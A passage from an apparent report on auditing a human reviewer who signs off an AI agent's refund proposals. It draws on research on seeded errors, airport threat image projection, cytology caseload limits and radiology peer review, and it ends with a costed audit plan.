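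Making people slow down does not reliably help them find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including forcing slower responses and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and the bursts also caused more false alarms.

Seeds work similarly, so they may improve a reviewer's performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for two rare letters, T and O, and added seeded trials in which one letter appeared four times as often as the other. Students found the frequently seeded letter 78.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% without seeds. They found the other letter 69.9% of the time with seeds and 66.9% without, a difference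 that chance could explain. If the shop seeds only inflated amounts, its reviewer may get better at spotting those but not fake photographs.

Becker and colleagues added one seeded trial for every five real ones, far more than an employer could realistically add, so a few seeds a day may help less. Becker and colleagues also recommend telling people immediately when they miss a seed. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item makes the rare-target effect worse, probably because most of it confirms that there was no target. Giving feedback only on the seeds avoids this problem.

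If seeded errors make reviewers more alert, a team that audits for a month and then stops can't assume the catch rate it measured will last. It should keep seeding a few errors permanently.

### Airports, cytology laboratories and radiology departments

Airports have the most experience with seeded errors. Their software projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was a projection. TSA's *Threat Image Projection* describes how the agency uses the system daily to test American security officers and shape their training.

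Screeners' scores on projected threats predict how well they find real objects. Buser and colleagues compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score raised the odds of passing a covert test by almost 50%. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected threats, so the projected threats were too easy.

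Unrealistic images explain only a small part of this. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that about one image in six showed a threat at an odd angle to everything else in the bag, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimate that without that flaw, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Projecting threats onto moderately cluttered bags makes the flaw less common. The shop could likewise plant its errors in orders with several items and a long message.

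The evidence that projected threats improve detection is thinner. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a growing share of projected threats over four years, but they may have come to recognise the images. The system also couldn't measure false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. Screeners may also assume that a bag is safe once they learn from the software that the suspicious object isn't a test. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep doing covert tests.

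American cytology laboratories combine a caseload limit with re-review. Their staff examine cells under a microscope, most often for signs of cervical cancer. Federal rules allow one person to screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and fewer if they work less than eight hours. This maximum is not supposed to be a target. Roberson (2012) quotes the requirement that each person's limit depend on their performance and be reassessed at least every six months. A colleague must also re-examine at least 10% of the cervical cases that the first person called negative.

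In practice, laboratories often set a screener's limit at the maximum. An inspector told Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, that he thought they did this for 95–99% of their screeners. He had never seen a laboratory notice that a screener had exceeded their limit before he did the calculation himself. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytopathology committee, said that regulators chose the original numbers "without any scientific backing".

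There is better evidence that a high caseload makes screeners miss more. CAP Today cites several studies in which accuracy fell as the number of slides rose, and reports professional advice that a laboratory's average should not exceed 70 slides a day. New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) has proposed a maximum of 80 gynaecological slides. Moriarty credits workload limits with much of the improvement in cytology since 1988. But laboratories also adopted new ways of preparing slides, automated screening and a test for the virus that causes most cervical cancers, so nobody can isolate the effect of the limits.

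Re-examining 10% of negatives is useful mainly as an audit. If a screener misses five abnormal slides a year and a colleague re-examines a random tenth of the negatives, the colleague will see one of the missed slides every two years on average. The colleague also knows that the screener found nothing, so the re-review isn't blind.

Peer review in radiology has the same weakness. A colleague re-reads a sample of scans, usually with the original report in view, and records any disagreement. The double-reading studies show that a second reader finds errors, but not that the first reader misses fewer afterwards.

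Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether seeds could replace a second reader. In their laboratory, either two people searched every image, or one person searched each image and used the time saved to search seeded images. The seeded images raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. With seeds, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. In the experiment with more realistic tumours, they were about equally good at telling targets from harmless shapes with or without seeds. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. The study had only seven pairs of participants, none of them radiologists, so a modest benefit remains possible.

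### An audit plan for the refund shop

Before the audit starts, the shop should decide how much loss it can accept. Ten of the 60 refunds its reviewer sees each day are wrong, costing an average of $300 each. If the shop can accept losing $900 a day, the reviewer can miss three of the ten and has to catch at least 70%. The audit runs for 25 working days.

| Measure | Sample | The step fails if | What changes |
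|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 50 seeds, two a day | The reviewer catches fewer than 35 | Use the logs to find out why: improve the screen, allow more time, or retrain or replace the reviewer |
| Catch rate by position | 25 seeds in each half of the hour | The reviewer catches at least eight fewer in the second half | Shorten reviewing blocks to 30 minutes |
| Wrong approvals | Blind re-review of 200 approved refunds | More than 12 are wrong | Build new seeds from the errors found, and add a second reviewer for the types affected |
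| False rejections | Blind re-review of 100 refusals | More than 40 were correct refunds | Clarify the refund rules and remove any reward for refusing |
| Time | Logs of every refund | The reviewer approves more than 5% within 20 seconds | Cut the caseload, and treat those refunds as unreviewed |

The limit of 35 seeds is a compromise. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 86% would fail about once in 1,000 audits, and one whose true rate is 60% would pass about once in 10. More seeds would reduce both risks.

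Re-reviewing 300 refunds at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, which costs $1,500 at $30 an hour. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors still lets through about $15,000 of wrong refunds in the same period, so even a modest improvement would pay for the audit.

After any failure, the shop should make one change and repeat the test with seeded errors. Until the sign-off step passes, the shop should wait longer before paying large refunds and lower the amount the agent can propose. If the step fails a second time, the shop should stop counting sign-off as a safeguard. The agent should then propose only refunds the shop would pay without review, and employees should handle the rest themselves.
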